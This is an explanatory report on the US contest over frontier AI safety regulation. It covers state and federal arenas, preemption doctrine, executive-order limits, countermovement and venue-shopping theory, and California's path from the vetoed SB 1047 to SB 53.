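# State, Federal and Executive Arenas in the US Fight over AI Safety Regulation

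## Who is contesting AI regulation, and which institutions can decide it

Since 2024 Americans have argued over what rules the developers of advanced AI should follow and who gets to write them. Congress has passed no general AI law, but state legislatures have passed many laws on AI. The Brennan Center's *Trump's AI Order Is More Bark than Bite* (2025) counts more than 149 key AI laws in at least 40 states since 2019, from both Republican and Democratic governments, on matters such as hiring and health care. The sharpest dispute is over a much smaller group of state laws that apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. State governments, Congress, the White House, federal agencies and the courts all have some say over whether those laws stand. Each is an arena, an institution that can make an authoritative decision on an issue, which political scientists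 usually call a "venue".

### The two sides, and how loosely the labels fit

AI safety advocates want rules that make a catastrophe from advanced AI less likely. A fact sheet on one House bill, from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026), lists the usual concerns: cybersecurity, biosecurity, help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and loss of control over the AI. Most of the proposed remedies involve disclosure and checks, such as requiring developers to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and allow outside audits. Safety advocates don't necessarily object to Congress writing these rules, as long as they are strong. When two House members proposed federal rules in June 2026 along with a three-year override of state laws, one safety group complained that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes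 three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

Accelerationists want AI developed faster, with few new rules. The name comes from effective accelerationism, an online movement that treats faster technological progress as a moral good. In October 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published what Fortune (2023) called an effective-accelerationist manifesto. He argued that slowing AI would lead to deaths that AI would have prevented: "Any deceleration of AI will cost lives" (quoted in a separate Fortune article, 2023). Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums but cannot coordinate with candidates), supports the cause in elections. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) described its backers as tech executives and investors pushing rapid AI development and lighter regulation.

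Opponents of state laws make a more mundane argument to legislators, which is that fifty states will produce a patchwork of rules. *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership*, from Andreessen's firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), warns that a startup facing a new state law has to pull engineers off its product to comply, and that a patchwork could cripple small companies while only burdening large platforms. The firm wants Congress to govern the design, construction and performance of models, and states to keep the power to police harmful uses within their borders. This division might be a compromise for most state AI laws, but it would override almost everything in the frontier laws, because they regulate developers and not users.

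Both labels are loose, since many defenders of state AI laws have no particular view about AI catastrophes. Labor unions and consumer advocates joined the opposition to the June 2026 draft, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). VanDruff and Gorecki (2025), in *New Executive Order Targets State AI Laws*, noted extensive pushback from bipartisan coalitions of state attorneys general. Nearly 300 state lawmakers signed a letter by a South Carolina Republican against federal efforts to curtail state AI laws, and Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, insisted on his state's right to pass its own, according to The Daily Upside's *Silicon Valley's Most Prestigious VC Pitches AI Regulatory Ideas to Congress*. Child-safety groups may be the most powerful of these defenders. Charlie Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles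 to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, wrote that Republican-led attempts to override state laws have typically included some concession to them.

The other camp is just as mixed. OpenAI and a16z both supported a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in 2025, according to Fortune (2025), and a company can want that simply because it would rather deal with one regulator. Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, asked Congress to override state AI laws, including one he had signed. Adam Thierer cited that request in his testimony to the hearing *AI at a Crossroads* to support the patchwork argument. Even the groups that best fit the accelerationist label accept some rules. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Leading the Future says it supports "sensible guardrails", and a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* includes protection against catastrophic cyber and national security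 risks and a national standard for model transparency. A group's position on a state law is therefore weak evidence of whether it is accelerationist or concerned about catastrophe.

### What each arena can decide

A state legislature can regulate without federal permission. States hold what the Supreme Court calls the police power, the general authority to govern for public health, safety and welfare. The legislature passes a bill, and the governor signs or vetoes it. Once in force, the law binds companies until a court blocks it, Congress overrides it or the state repeals it, so the burden of removing it falls on those who object. According to EDUCAUSE's *Trump Signs AI Executive Order as States Implement AI Laws*, California's frontier law took effect on January 1, 2026, and New York's takes effect a year later.

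Congress can override state AI laws. It can also write a national standard and let the states help enforce it. Under the bill that Trahan's office described, state attorneys general would share enforcement with the federal attorney general. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) looked at earlier technologies, from nuclear power to genetically modified food, and found that one of Congress's main reasons for overriding states was to stop conflicting laws from fragmenting a national industry. Passing a bill is hard, because it needs both chambers and then either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. A measure attached to a must-pass bill, such as the annual defense bill, can get further than it would alone because Congress is under strong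 pressure to enact the larger bill.

The president signs or vetoes federal bills and gives orders to the executive branch. Under one such order, the attorney general set up the AI Litigation Task Force at the Department of Justice to challenge state AI laws in court.

Federal agencies have only the powers that statutes give them. An agency can override state law, much as a statute can, by issuing a valid regulation within those powers, but a statement it makes without such authority is only an opinion. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, sought comment on a policy statement under which federal law would displace laws like Colorado's AI Act wherever they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law,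 according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). A court would settle that question, and the Brennan Center points out that judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of the statutes it administers, because the Supreme Court has overturned the doctrine that required them to.

Courts can block a state law only after somebody sues. The challenger must show either that a federal law displaces the state law or that the state law violates the Constitution. Opponents of state AI laws have put a good deal of hope in the constitutional ground. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states, and courts have inferred from this an implied limit on state laws, called the "dormant" Commerce Clause. a16z's *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* uses it to argue that states should regulate harmful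 uses within their borders and leave model development elsewhere alone. The argument is attractive because it requires no act of Congress.

Bullock, who writes for the legal think tank LawAI, doubts the argument that state AI laws unconstitutionally burden interstate commerce. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court held that state laws generally survive unless they purposely discriminate against out-of-state businesses, which these AI laws don't. Opponents therefore rely on *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), which lets a court strike down a law whose burden on commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. But *Pike* concerned a rule that Arizona cantaloupes had to be packed in Arizona, and the Court said explicitly that it was not dealing with safety legislation. To win, a challenger would have to persuade a judge that a state's safety law does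 little for safety, a policy judgment that courts usually leave to legislatures. Bullock's reading seems the better one for the frontier laws, though Bullock grants that a law favoring a state's own AI companies would probably be struck down.

### How federal law displaces state law

Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. Its basis is the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds state judges to it. Courts must still decide when a particular federal law displaces a particular state law. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023), a primer for members of Congress, divides these cases into two kinds.

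In express preemption the federal statute or regulation says which state laws it displaces, and courts argue over the wording. In implied preemption the text doesn't say, and courts infer the displacement in one of three ways:

- Federal regulation is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that it occupies the whole field. Nuclear safety is an example.
- Nobody can obey both laws. The Supreme Court's illustration is a federal ban on avocados with more than 7% oil alongside a state ban on avocados with less than 8%.
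- Both laws can be obeyed, but the state law is an obstacle to what Congress was trying to achieve.

Courts sometimes start by presuming that Congress did not mean to displace the states' police powers. The Supreme Court has invoked this presumption inconsistently, so neither side can count on it.

Most of the political argument is about a different distinction, between a federal ceiling, which bars stricter state rules, and a federal floor, which sets a minimum and lets states go further.

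Suppose a state requires every frontier developer to undergo an annual safety audit. Congress then passes a law that requires developers to publish a safety plan but does not mention audits. Whether the state's audit requirement remains in force depends on the federal law's other provisions.

Congress could bar states from imposing safety requirements on developers "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones. Many existing statutes use that phrase. A state could then no longer require an audit that federal law does not, even though a developer could easily publish the federally required plan and also hire an auditor. California slaughterhouses could also comply with both state and federal rules, but in *National Meat Association v. Harris* the Supreme Court held that a clause with this wording displaced the state rules. The state could still require the same published plan that federal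 law requires, and it could probably let injured people sue for damages when a developer failed to publish one.

Suppose Congress set a floor, with a savings clause (a provision that protects certain state laws from preemption) for any state law that gives the public greater protection. The state audit requirement would stand, and the developer would have to comply with both laws. The federal law would preempt a state law that let developers keep their plans secret. A floor leaves open who judges which law protects the public more. An audit is plainly stricter than no audit, but two different audit regimes might be hard to rank. Some consumer finance statutes let a federal agency make this kind of decision, and forbid it to find a state law inconsistent with federal law if the state law protects consumers better.

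If Congress said nothing about state law, the challenger has to rely on implied preemption. A developer can obey both laws, and a single duty to publish a plan is hardly a pervasive scheme, so the challenger is left arguing that the state audit requirement is an obstacle to what Congress wanted. That argument depends on why Congress left audits out. In *Geier v. American Honda*, the Supreme Court found that federal regulators had deliberately given carmakers a choice of safety devices, so a state lawsuit over a missing airbag could not go ahead. In *Williamson v. Mazda*, regulators had allowed a choice between two kinds of seatbelt, but the lawsuit survived because preserving that choice was not a significant goal of the rule. By the same logic, the audit requirement is at risk if Congress considered audits and chose to spare developers the cost, but it probably stands if Congress never considered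 them. Some justices would like to drop the obstacle test, though as of 2023 theirs was a minority view.

A moratorium like the one proposed in 2025, which would stop states from enforcing their AI laws for years, is harsher than any of these. The state could not enforce its audit requirement, and the moratorium by itself would not replace it with a federal duty.

### Why an executive order cannot void a state law

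An executive order is a written directive from the president, and it does not by itself override state law. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021) gives the basic rule that an order has legal effect only if its authority comes from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. In the leading case, President Truman ordered the seizure of most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court held the order unconstitutional because neither source authorized it. *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) is closer to the present problem. President George W. Bush had issued a memorandum directing state courts to give effect to a ruling of the International Court of Justice. The Court held that the memorandum did not bind them, even though presidents have more power of their own in foreign affairs than in domestic matters.

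If Congress passed a statute delegating power over state AI laws to the president, an executive order under that statute might displace some of them. The Brennan Center notes that Congress has delegated no such power, and Bullock adds that the executive order of December 2025 does not purport to preempt anything.

An executive order can still put pressure on states. It can direct the Justice Department to sue, but the department must base its lawsuit on a federal statute or the Constitution because the order itself provides no grounds. It can also tell agencies to look for grants to withhold, though this faces legal obstacles too. When President Trump tried to deny federal grants to "sanctuary" cities, a federal appeals court held that the power to attach such conditions belongs to Congress. Bullock nonetheless thinks the threat to grants is the part of the 2025 order most likely to affect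 state legislation. The reasoning is persuasive, since a small state that depends on federal money may drop its bill rather than risk losing in court. The pressure may not last, because a later president can generally revoke the order easily.

### The sequence from 2024 to December 2026

California's governor vetoed a frontier AI safety bill in 2024 and signed a lighter one in September 2025. New York and Illinois later enacted their own laws. Opponents of state laws turned to Congress in 2025, where the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but the Senate removed it (Ropes & Gray, *Trump Attempts to Preempt State AI Regulation Through Executive Order*, 2025). After a second attempt through the annual defense bill failed, President Trump signed an executive order on December 11 seeking to preempt state AI regulation. In 2026 the contest spread to lawsuits, campaign spending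 and several House bills, none of which had become law by the end of November. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, and Broadband Breakfast reports that the leading bill's text is changing to protect stronger state rules.

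## What theories of countermovements and venue choice predict

Sociologists and political scientists have studied many disputes that moved from one arena to another, including those over abortion, guns, forests and nuclear power. Sociologists who study movements ask how activists and their opponents change each other's behavior. Scholars of public policy focus more on why a group takes an issue to one institution rather than another, and what happens to the policy afterward. Meyer (2003) tried to connect the two fields in *Social Movements and Public Policy*. The fields agree on much but disagree about how carefully groups choose their arenas.

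### How a countermovement forms

A countermovement is a movement that forms to oppose the goals of an existing one. The standard account of how the two interact is *Movements, Countermovements, and the Structure of Political Opportunity* (1996), by the sociologists David Meyer and Suzanne Staggenborg. They thought that much of what activists do is respond to other activists, and that most earlier researchers had missed this by treating a movement as a challenger to the state. According to Vidomus (2011), in *Kontrahnutí v perspektivách sociologie sociálních hnutí*, a Czech review of the field, they preferred to call the two sides "opposing movements" once a conflict had gone on for a while, because by then it matters little who started it.

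Meyer and Staggenborg give three conditions under which a countermovement is likely to arise:

- The movement shows signs of success. It need not have changed a law yet, since getting an issue onto the public agenda or into the news can be enough.
- Its goals threaten the interests of some part of the population.
- Political allies are available to help the opposition organize.

The second condition depends partly on how people describe the threat. A plan to protect one stretch of forest provokes less opposition than a cause that people connect with family, prosperity or freedom. Simin Fadaee, in a chapter of Derichs and Fennert's *Women's Movements and Countermovements* (2014), quotes the article's proposition that a lasting countermovement is more likely when opponents can portray the conflict as about "larger value cleavages in society".

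The article's example of a failed countermovement is the tobacco companies' attempt to start one against restrictions on smoking in public. The companies had plenty of money and an obvious interest, but many smokers supported the restrictions, so opposition among ordinary citizens stayed weak and scattered. Money and a threatened interest were not enough without a public that felt wronged. The companies could still lobby, and Vidomus notes that elites under threat may back an ordinary pressure group instead of a movement.

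The size of the success matters too. Mayer Zald and Bert Useem (1987) thought that a crushing victory leaves opponents without hope and so provokes no countermovement. Such victories are rare. More often, an early win prompts the other side to organize. James Jasper and Jane Poulsen (1993) compared three campaigns against animal experiments in which the protesters had similar resources and used similar tactics. The first campaign stopped the experiments completely. Later campaigns had less and less success, and some of the institutions they targeted continued their experiments. Jasper and Poulsen attribute this to research institutions, which had organized in the meantime. They shared information, helped colleagues under attack, and learned to hide their weak points and avoid arrogant public statements.

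Three campaigns are a small sample, and activists may have picked the easiest target first. But historians describe a similar pattern in other movements. The Knights of Labor, an American labor organization of the 1880s, grew very fast and won quickly, and employers then organized against it so effectively that it collapsed.

Opposing movements need not grow at the same rate. *Growth and Decline of Opposing Movements* (2021), by Eulalie Laschever and Meyer, followed 26 gun control groups and 29 gun rights groups in the United States. They found that both sides grew during policy fights and after events that drew attention to guns, but that the gun rights side, which had steadier income and depended much less on dramatic events, kept growing for longer. This is good evidence against the rough symmetry between opponents that earlier theory assumed.

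### Why opponents follow each other, and why the conflict lasts

Meyer and Staggenborg call a movement and its countermovement "tightly coupled" when one side's actions largely determine the other's demands, tactics and choice of arena. They expect coupling to be especially tight on the choice of arena. If one side enters an arena where the outcome is open, the other has little choice but to follow, because staying away would concede the decision. A side that loses in one arena has a reason to look for another.

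Groups also leave an arena because they have won it. Once officials have adopted a movement's program, its organizers can spend their money elsewhere. Samuel Peleg, who studied the Israeli settler movement Gush Emunim and its opponent Peace Now, objected in 2000 that neither side in a real conflict can risk abandoning an arena. Vidomus thinks this criticism of Meyer and Staggenborg is unfair, because they were writing about arenas that one side already controls, whereas Peleg had studied two evenly matched movements without good connections to the state. Vidomus seems right, but Peleg's objection is still a useful reminder that a group can start a campaign in a new arena without leaving the old one.

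The main example is abortion in the United States, which Staggenborg (2024) brought up to date in *Movement and Countermovement Mobilization in the US Abortion Conflict*. Opponents of abortion had begun to organize before 1973, in response to reforms in several states and the opening of a freestanding clinic in New York. When *Roe v. Wade* legalized abortion nationwide that year, they immediately sought a constitutional amendment in Congress. After that failed, they spread to state legislatures, the courts and the streets outside clinics. Abortion rights groups followed them into these venues. Their national organizations became more professional, which helped them lobby and litigate, while their state affiliates fought bills and local volunteers escorted women past the protesters.

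In 1992 the Supreme Court declined to overturn *Roe* but allowed restrictions such as a 24-hour waiting period. Both sides eagerly announced that they had lost. Staggenborg reads this as a sign that both understood how well a threat attracts supporters. She adds that movements also need some victories to keep going.

The Court overturned *Roe* in 2022, after President Trump had appointed three justices who opposed abortion. This time the winners argued among themselves about what to do next, while abortion rights supporters took the fight to state elections and ballot measures. A Supreme Court defeat has therefore set off a large countermobilization on each side of the conflict. Meyer and Staggenborg drew much of their theory from this same conflict, so its good fit with the theory is weaker evidence than a good fit in a new case would be.

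Meyer and Staggenborg attribute the persistence of the abortion conflict after *Roe* to divided authority. They expect movements and countermovements to arise and survive more easily in federal countries, such as the United States, Canada and Germany, than in unitary ones, such as France and Italy. A federal country has several levels of government that can compete with each other, so a group that loses at one level can often find officials at another who will take up its cause. The separation of powers creates similar opportunities within a single level. Because no victory is complete or secure, the losing side keeps hope and the winning side stays alert.

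*Social Movements, Parties, and Partisan Federalism* (2021) treats the fight over voting rules after the 2020 election as a contest between a movement and a countermovement inside the institutions of American federalism. It describes a drive by Trump supporters to take over local party posts while legislators in 49 states introduced nearly 1,000 bills with provisions to expand voting.

Peleg disagreed about the cause. He concluded that a society divided over basic values matters much more than a divided government, because Israel had a long conflict of this kind despite being a unitary state. That case shows that a long conflict can occur without divided authority, but a single country can't rule out that divided authority also makes a difference. The two explanations are hard to separate in the United States, which has had plenty of both kinds of division.

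Opposing movements don't always respond to each other, either. In 2008 Meyer and Staggenborg returned to abortion in *Opposing movement strategies in U.S. abortion politics*, using events the *New York Times* reported between 1959 and 1996. They divided strategy into the choice of arena, tactics and demands. When one side had the upper hand, it largely decided what the fight was about and where it took place, according to Vidomus. In long stretches without a major victory or critical event, each side made its demands more or less independently of the other. The theory should therefore be most accurate just after a big win or loss, and less accurate in quiet years.

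### Losers, audiences and policy monopolies

Policy scholars had reached some of the same conclusions much earlier. In *The Semisovereign People* (1960), the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider compared politics to a fight in front of a crowd. The crowd is far larger than the two fighters, so if it joins in, it will probably decide the result. The winning fighter therefore wants the crowd to stay out, while the losing one has every reason to draw it in.

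Schattschneider also applied this to federalism. Keeping a dispute local is one way to keep it small, while taking it to the national government can enlarge it. An argument about states' rights may therefore be an argument about who gets to take part. This suggests that people may adapt their constitutional principles to their interests, so it is useful to check whether a group defends the same level of government after its fortunes change.

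In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones asked how an apparently secure policy can suddenly collapse. Their central idea is the policy monopoly, a small set of institutions and interests that controls an issue with the help of a favorable public image. Their best-known example is civilian nuclear power in the 1950s, which most Americans associated with cheap energy and progress. The Atomic Energy Commission and a single joint committee of Congress controlled it, and both were so enthusiastic about it that critics had little hope of persuading either.

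From the late 1960s, opponents of nuclear power took their worries about safety and the environment to licensing hearings, courts, state regulators and congressional committees other than the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. The publicity made nuclear power look more dangerous, and as its image worsened, more politicians and agencies wanted a say in it. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 and abolished the joint committee three years later. Baumgartner and Jones use the case to argue that a policy's image and the arena where it is decided reinforce each other, which is why a policy may hardly change for decades and then change very fast.

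In Schattschneider's crowd analogy, a losing group wins by bringing in more people. But for Baumgartner and Jones, it may be enough to find one sympathetic judge or committee chair with the authority to act. They call this search for a friendlier institution venue shopping. It can be quiet and quite elitist, and a wealthy industry can do it as well as a protest movement can.

### Groups that do not calculate so well

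Pralle (2003), in *Venue Shopping, Political Strategy, and Policy Change*, supports Baumgartner and Jones's theory but thinks most studies make groups look too calculating. She studied Canadian campaigners who took a domestic forest dispute to international arenas.

Venue shopping can be experimental. A group may try an arena because the last one failed, without much idea of its chances in the new one. Groups also choose arenas partly to suit their own skills and needs. An organization of lawyers will probably think of suing, and one that depends on small donors may prefer a public campaign to a quiet negotiation, even if the negotiation would achieve more. Finally, groups learn. If campaigners come to see logging as a problem of foreign demand for timber, they will start to look for arenas abroad, whether or not they have just lost at home. Pralle argues that these factors affect how often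 groups change arenas, and so how quickly policy changes. Other researchers have since examined arena choice in larger samples of interest groups.

A group that chooses this way will sometimes choose badly, and even a sensible choice can backfire once opponents respond. In a 2006 article, Pralle compared lawn pesticide politics in Canada and the United States, and the history of that issue provides two examples.

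In 1991 the US Supreme Court ruled, in a case about the small town of Casey, Wisconsin, that federal pesticide law did not stop towns from regulating pesticides. The main effect of the town's victory was to send the pesticide industry to the state legislatures, most of which went on to bar local pesticide rules.

The town of Hudson, Quebec, restricted lawn pesticides in the same year. Two lawn-care companies sued, but this time the industry's choice of arena backfired. Canada's Supreme Court upheld the bylaw in 2001, which gave other towns a precedent. Local bans spread, and Quebec and Ontario later restricted lawn pesticides province-wide.

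### The objection that "political opportunity" explains too much

Meyer and Staggenborg's theory belongs to a larger tradition that explains what movements do by the political opportunities around them. Almeida (2019) lists the usual opportunities as conflict among elites, access to institutions, changing electoral alignments, outside allies and declining repression. Meyer and Staggenborg added that a movement and its opponents change each other's opportunities when they act.

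Critics complain that a list like this can explain anything. Meyer himself and William Gamson warned in 1996 that the concept of political opportunity could become "a sponge" that absorbs everything around a movement, and Meyer and Minkoff (2004) repeat the warning. Jeff Goodwin and James Jasper were harsher in 1999. They argued that the concept is meant to explain too much, which leaves little room for activists' own decisions, and that it explains too little, because its mechanical picture of opportunity doesn't fit many movements.

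Doug McAdam found that Black Americans mobilized for civil rights as political access grew and repression declined, but other researchers have found people mobilizing because opportunities were closing. *Opportunity for Whom?* (Ramos 2008) concluded that the research made it difficult to tell whether people mobilize in response to growing or shrinking opportunities.

Countermovements make this worse. If a movement wins a new law and its opponents then double in size, a theorist can say that the law threatened them. If the opponents shrink instead, the theorist can say that the law closed off their opportunities. Zald and Useem's exception for crushing victories has the same weakness, since theorists may be tempted to call a victory crushing only after seeing that nobody fought back.

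Goldstone (2004) responded by giving up the checklist of opportunities in favor of studying a movement's relations with everyone around it, including its countermovements. Meyer and Minkoff kept the concept but asked researchers to specify who has an opportunity, and to do what. They tested several definitions on data from the American civil rights movement, and the results depended on the definition. This is a fair reply to the charge that the concept is useless, though it means accepting that much of the earlier work was too vague. Anyone who uses the theory has to say beforehand what evidence would count against it.

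### Five predictions

The first four predictions come from Meyer and Staggenborg, with help from Schattschneider and from Baumgartner and Jones. The fifth is Pralle's.

1. Opposition to a movement grows after the movement visibly succeeds. The evidence for this would be new opposing groups, or a jump in the budgets of old ones, soon after a win or a near miss, with founders or donors who point to that event as their reason. It would count against the prediction if the opposition was already at full strength beforehand, or if it grew just as fast in places where the movement had achieved nothing.

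2. When one side starts to contest an arena where the outcome is open, the other soon follows. A good sign would be a group that had ignored an arena and began to lobby, sue or spend money there after its opponents arrived. If one side left an open arena to its opponents for a long time, the prediction would be wrong. Two sides that turn up together because a legislative session or an election has begun tell us very little.

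3. The side that loses moves next to an arena where its allies hold power. This requires more than a change of place. After the defeat, the loser's main new effort should go to an institution whose decision makers had already shown sympathy for its position. The prediction fails if the loser tries again in the same arena when nothing there has changed, or goes to a hostile one while a friendlier one is available.

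4. The conflict lasts as long as no arena can settle it. In that case the losers should respond to each decision by trying to undo it somewhere else, and the fight should die down once an institution makes a decision that no other can realistically reverse. Evidence against would be a side that gives up while it still has a promising arena left, or a fight that continues at full strength after such a decision.

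5. Groups choose some of their arenas by habit, identity and trial and error. Groups with the same goal and similar prospects would then pick different arenas, each close to what its staff and supporters already do, and some would try several at once and keep whatever worked. If very different groups all quickly settled on the arena with the best odds, Pralle's account would add little.

The fourth prediction is hard to refute in the United States because almost no institution there can permanently settle a national dispute. Even a Supreme Court ruling on the Constitution can be reversed by an amendment or, as *Roe* was, by later justices. The clearest evidence against the prediction would be one side giving up early.

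The third and fifth predictions conflict most directly. In Pralle's account, a group may stay in a losing arena because the work there suits it, or leave a winning one because it has come to see the problem differently. Either would count against the third prediction. A case from the abortion conflict also fits that prediction poorly. After 2022, abortion rights supporters won a ballot measure in Ohio, a strongly Republican state where they could expect little help from the legislature. They had found sympathetic voters rather than powerful allies. The prediction would hold if voters counted as "allies who hold power", but then almost no result could contradict it.

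When a move fails or backfires, it is hard to tell whether the group took a careful gamble or experimented blindly, because either can end badly. The lawn-care companies that sued Hudson, for example, may have had good legal advice and lost anyway. Evidence from before the result is more useful, such as what a group told its donors about its chances or whether it passed up a friendlier arena.

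## California: from the vetoed SB 1047 to SB 53

In 2023 the debate over safety rules for advanced AI centered on Washington. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of machine learning who had come to fear its dangers, testified to a Senate subcommittee in July. That autumn the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, held closed forums where senators heard from executives, researchers and advocacy groups. Senators made several proposals, but none became a general AI law.

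President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023 required companies to notify the federal government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. No known model had used that many at the time. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office.

### Why the bill's backers turned to Sacramento

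California's first proposal came shortly before the Biden order. In September 2023 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, published the outline of an AI safety bill, SB 294. It was an intent bill, which could not move through the legislature that year and served mainly to attract comments. The proposal would have required developers of the largest models to test them for dangers, disclose how they would respond to warning signs, and accept strong liability for foreseeable harm. Wiener had consulted the Alignment Research Center, a safety nonprofit whose founder, Paul Christiano, endorsed the idea.

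In *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, Senator Scott Wiener's office mentioned that Congress was weighing two proposals of its own, but did not yet criticize Congress. The office gave other reasons for acting. California was home to 35 of the world's top 50 AI companies and had already set its own policy on net neutrality. Wiener also thought society had made a mistake by letting social media spread before anyone had evaluated the risks.

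The tone had changed five months later, when Wiener introduced the full bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. His office's announcement, *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, described Congress as "paralyzed" and the future of Biden's order as in doubt. The order was then three months old, and it stayed in force until well after the bill was dead. The worry was that federal rules might disappear, with a presidential election nine months away. The announcement also presented the bill as a continuation of federal work. It came out on the day the new US AI Safety Institute launched a consortium to develop tests for AI systems, and Wiener proposed to write the resulting best practices into state law.

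The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth organization Encode Justice, and Economic Security California sponsored SB 1047. Each gave a statement for the launch, and none mentioned Congress. Nathan Calvin of the Center said that state government had an essential role in securing AI's benefits and avoiding its worst risks. Sneha Revanur of Encode Justice wanted better coordination between government, industry and communities, and Teri Olle of Economic Security California talked about a market dominated by a handful of companies. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called California "a natural place" to start because the technology had taken off there.

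Wiener cited inaction in Congress in early 2024, but the sponsoring groups did not, at least in public and at the launch. It is doubtful that this inaction was Wiener's original reason, since his office was already planning in September 2023 to bring a full bill in January 2024, and at that time it was describing Congress as active. Press releases are also imperfect evidence of motive, because politicians give the reasons they expect to persuade people, and many people find "Congress is paralyzed" persuasive.

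### How SB 1047 would have worked

The bill applied to "covered models". According to JD Supra, the version that Wiener introduced on February 7, 2024 set the threshold at 10^26 operations, as in Biden's order. The final version added a cost test. The Verge Today's *California ai safety bill 1047 vetoed gavin newsom* gives it as more than $100 million to train a model, or more than $10 million to fine-tune one (train an existing model further). The fine-tuning threshold mattered to companies that publish their models for anyone to modify, because the original developer remained responsible for the result if somebody spent less than $10 million on modifications.

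SB 1047 would have required the developer of a covered model to write and begin following a safety and security plan before training, and to be able to shut the model down completely. Before release, the developer had to test whether the model could cause or enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. The bill prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. It also required developers to hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. The bill also covered companies that rent out computing power for training, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee explained in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024).

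SB 1047 would have let the attorney general sue a developer whose violation caused serious harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum fine was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30% for later ones. If that computing power cost $100 million, the first fine could be up to $10 million. The standard of conduct was probably more important than the size of the fine. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, so a court could have found that a company followed its own safety plan but that the plan was too weak.

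The Senate first passed the bill 32–1 in May 2024. In August, Wiener amended it heavily after advice from industry, including by removing a proposed state agency, the Frontier Model Division, according to the entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Wiener's office announced the final votes on the milder bill in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* and *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. It passed the Assembly 49–15 and the Senate 29–9, with eight more senators voting against it than in May.

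### The argument for leaving it to Washington

OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener on August 21, 2024. It argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models, because the gravest risks concern national security and because a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and might drive engineers out of California. Eight California members of the US House had also intervened against the bill, a move that *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) calls unusual. They objected partly to its timing, saying that the science of testing models was young and that the federal standards body had not finished the guidance the bill expected developers to follow.

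Wiener answered OpenAI the same day. In the reply, archived on Longterm Wiki, he pointed out that OpenAI had not criticized a single provision of the bill, and that the bill would have the big laboratories do safety evaluations they had already publicly promised. He agreed that Congress would ideally handle the problem but did not expect it to. He had made the same argument more proudly to Fortune (2024), saying that California had repeatedly stepped in "to fill the void left by Congressional inaction". Data privacy was a favorite example, since Californians would have had no general privacy law if the state had waited for a federal one.

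The national security part of OpenAI's argument is serious. Federal agencies have classified intelligence about weapons and foreign hackers that a state emergency office lacks. But this is an argument for a federal law, and the choice in 2024 was between a state law and no law. Someone who accepts it could still support SB 1047 until Congress acts. The patchwork complaint was also weaker in 2024 than it later became, because no other state had a similar law that could conflict with California's. The House members' point about unfinished standards is harder to dismiss, because it applies to any legislature that writes detailed safety rules early, including Congress.

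### Newsom's veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In the veto message, Newsom (2024) gave three main reasons.

Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialized models might turn out to be as dangerous or more so, and that the bill could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that it applied stringent standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, regardless of whether the system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He thought the state should base its rules on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing, and that this bill did not.

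The first reason is an odd ground for a veto, because if small models are dangerous too, the natural remedy is a broader law. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, used the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The second reason is stronger, though it fits ordinary harms better than catastrophic ones. A model that can help design a pathogen has that ability whether its customers use it for virology or for recipes. Only the demand for evidence influenced what followed.

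Newsom vetoed SB 1047, as OpenAI and the House members wanted, but he rejected their view that California should leave the matter to Washington. He explicitly disagreed with those who said the state had no role in regulating the national security implications of AI, and added that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing.

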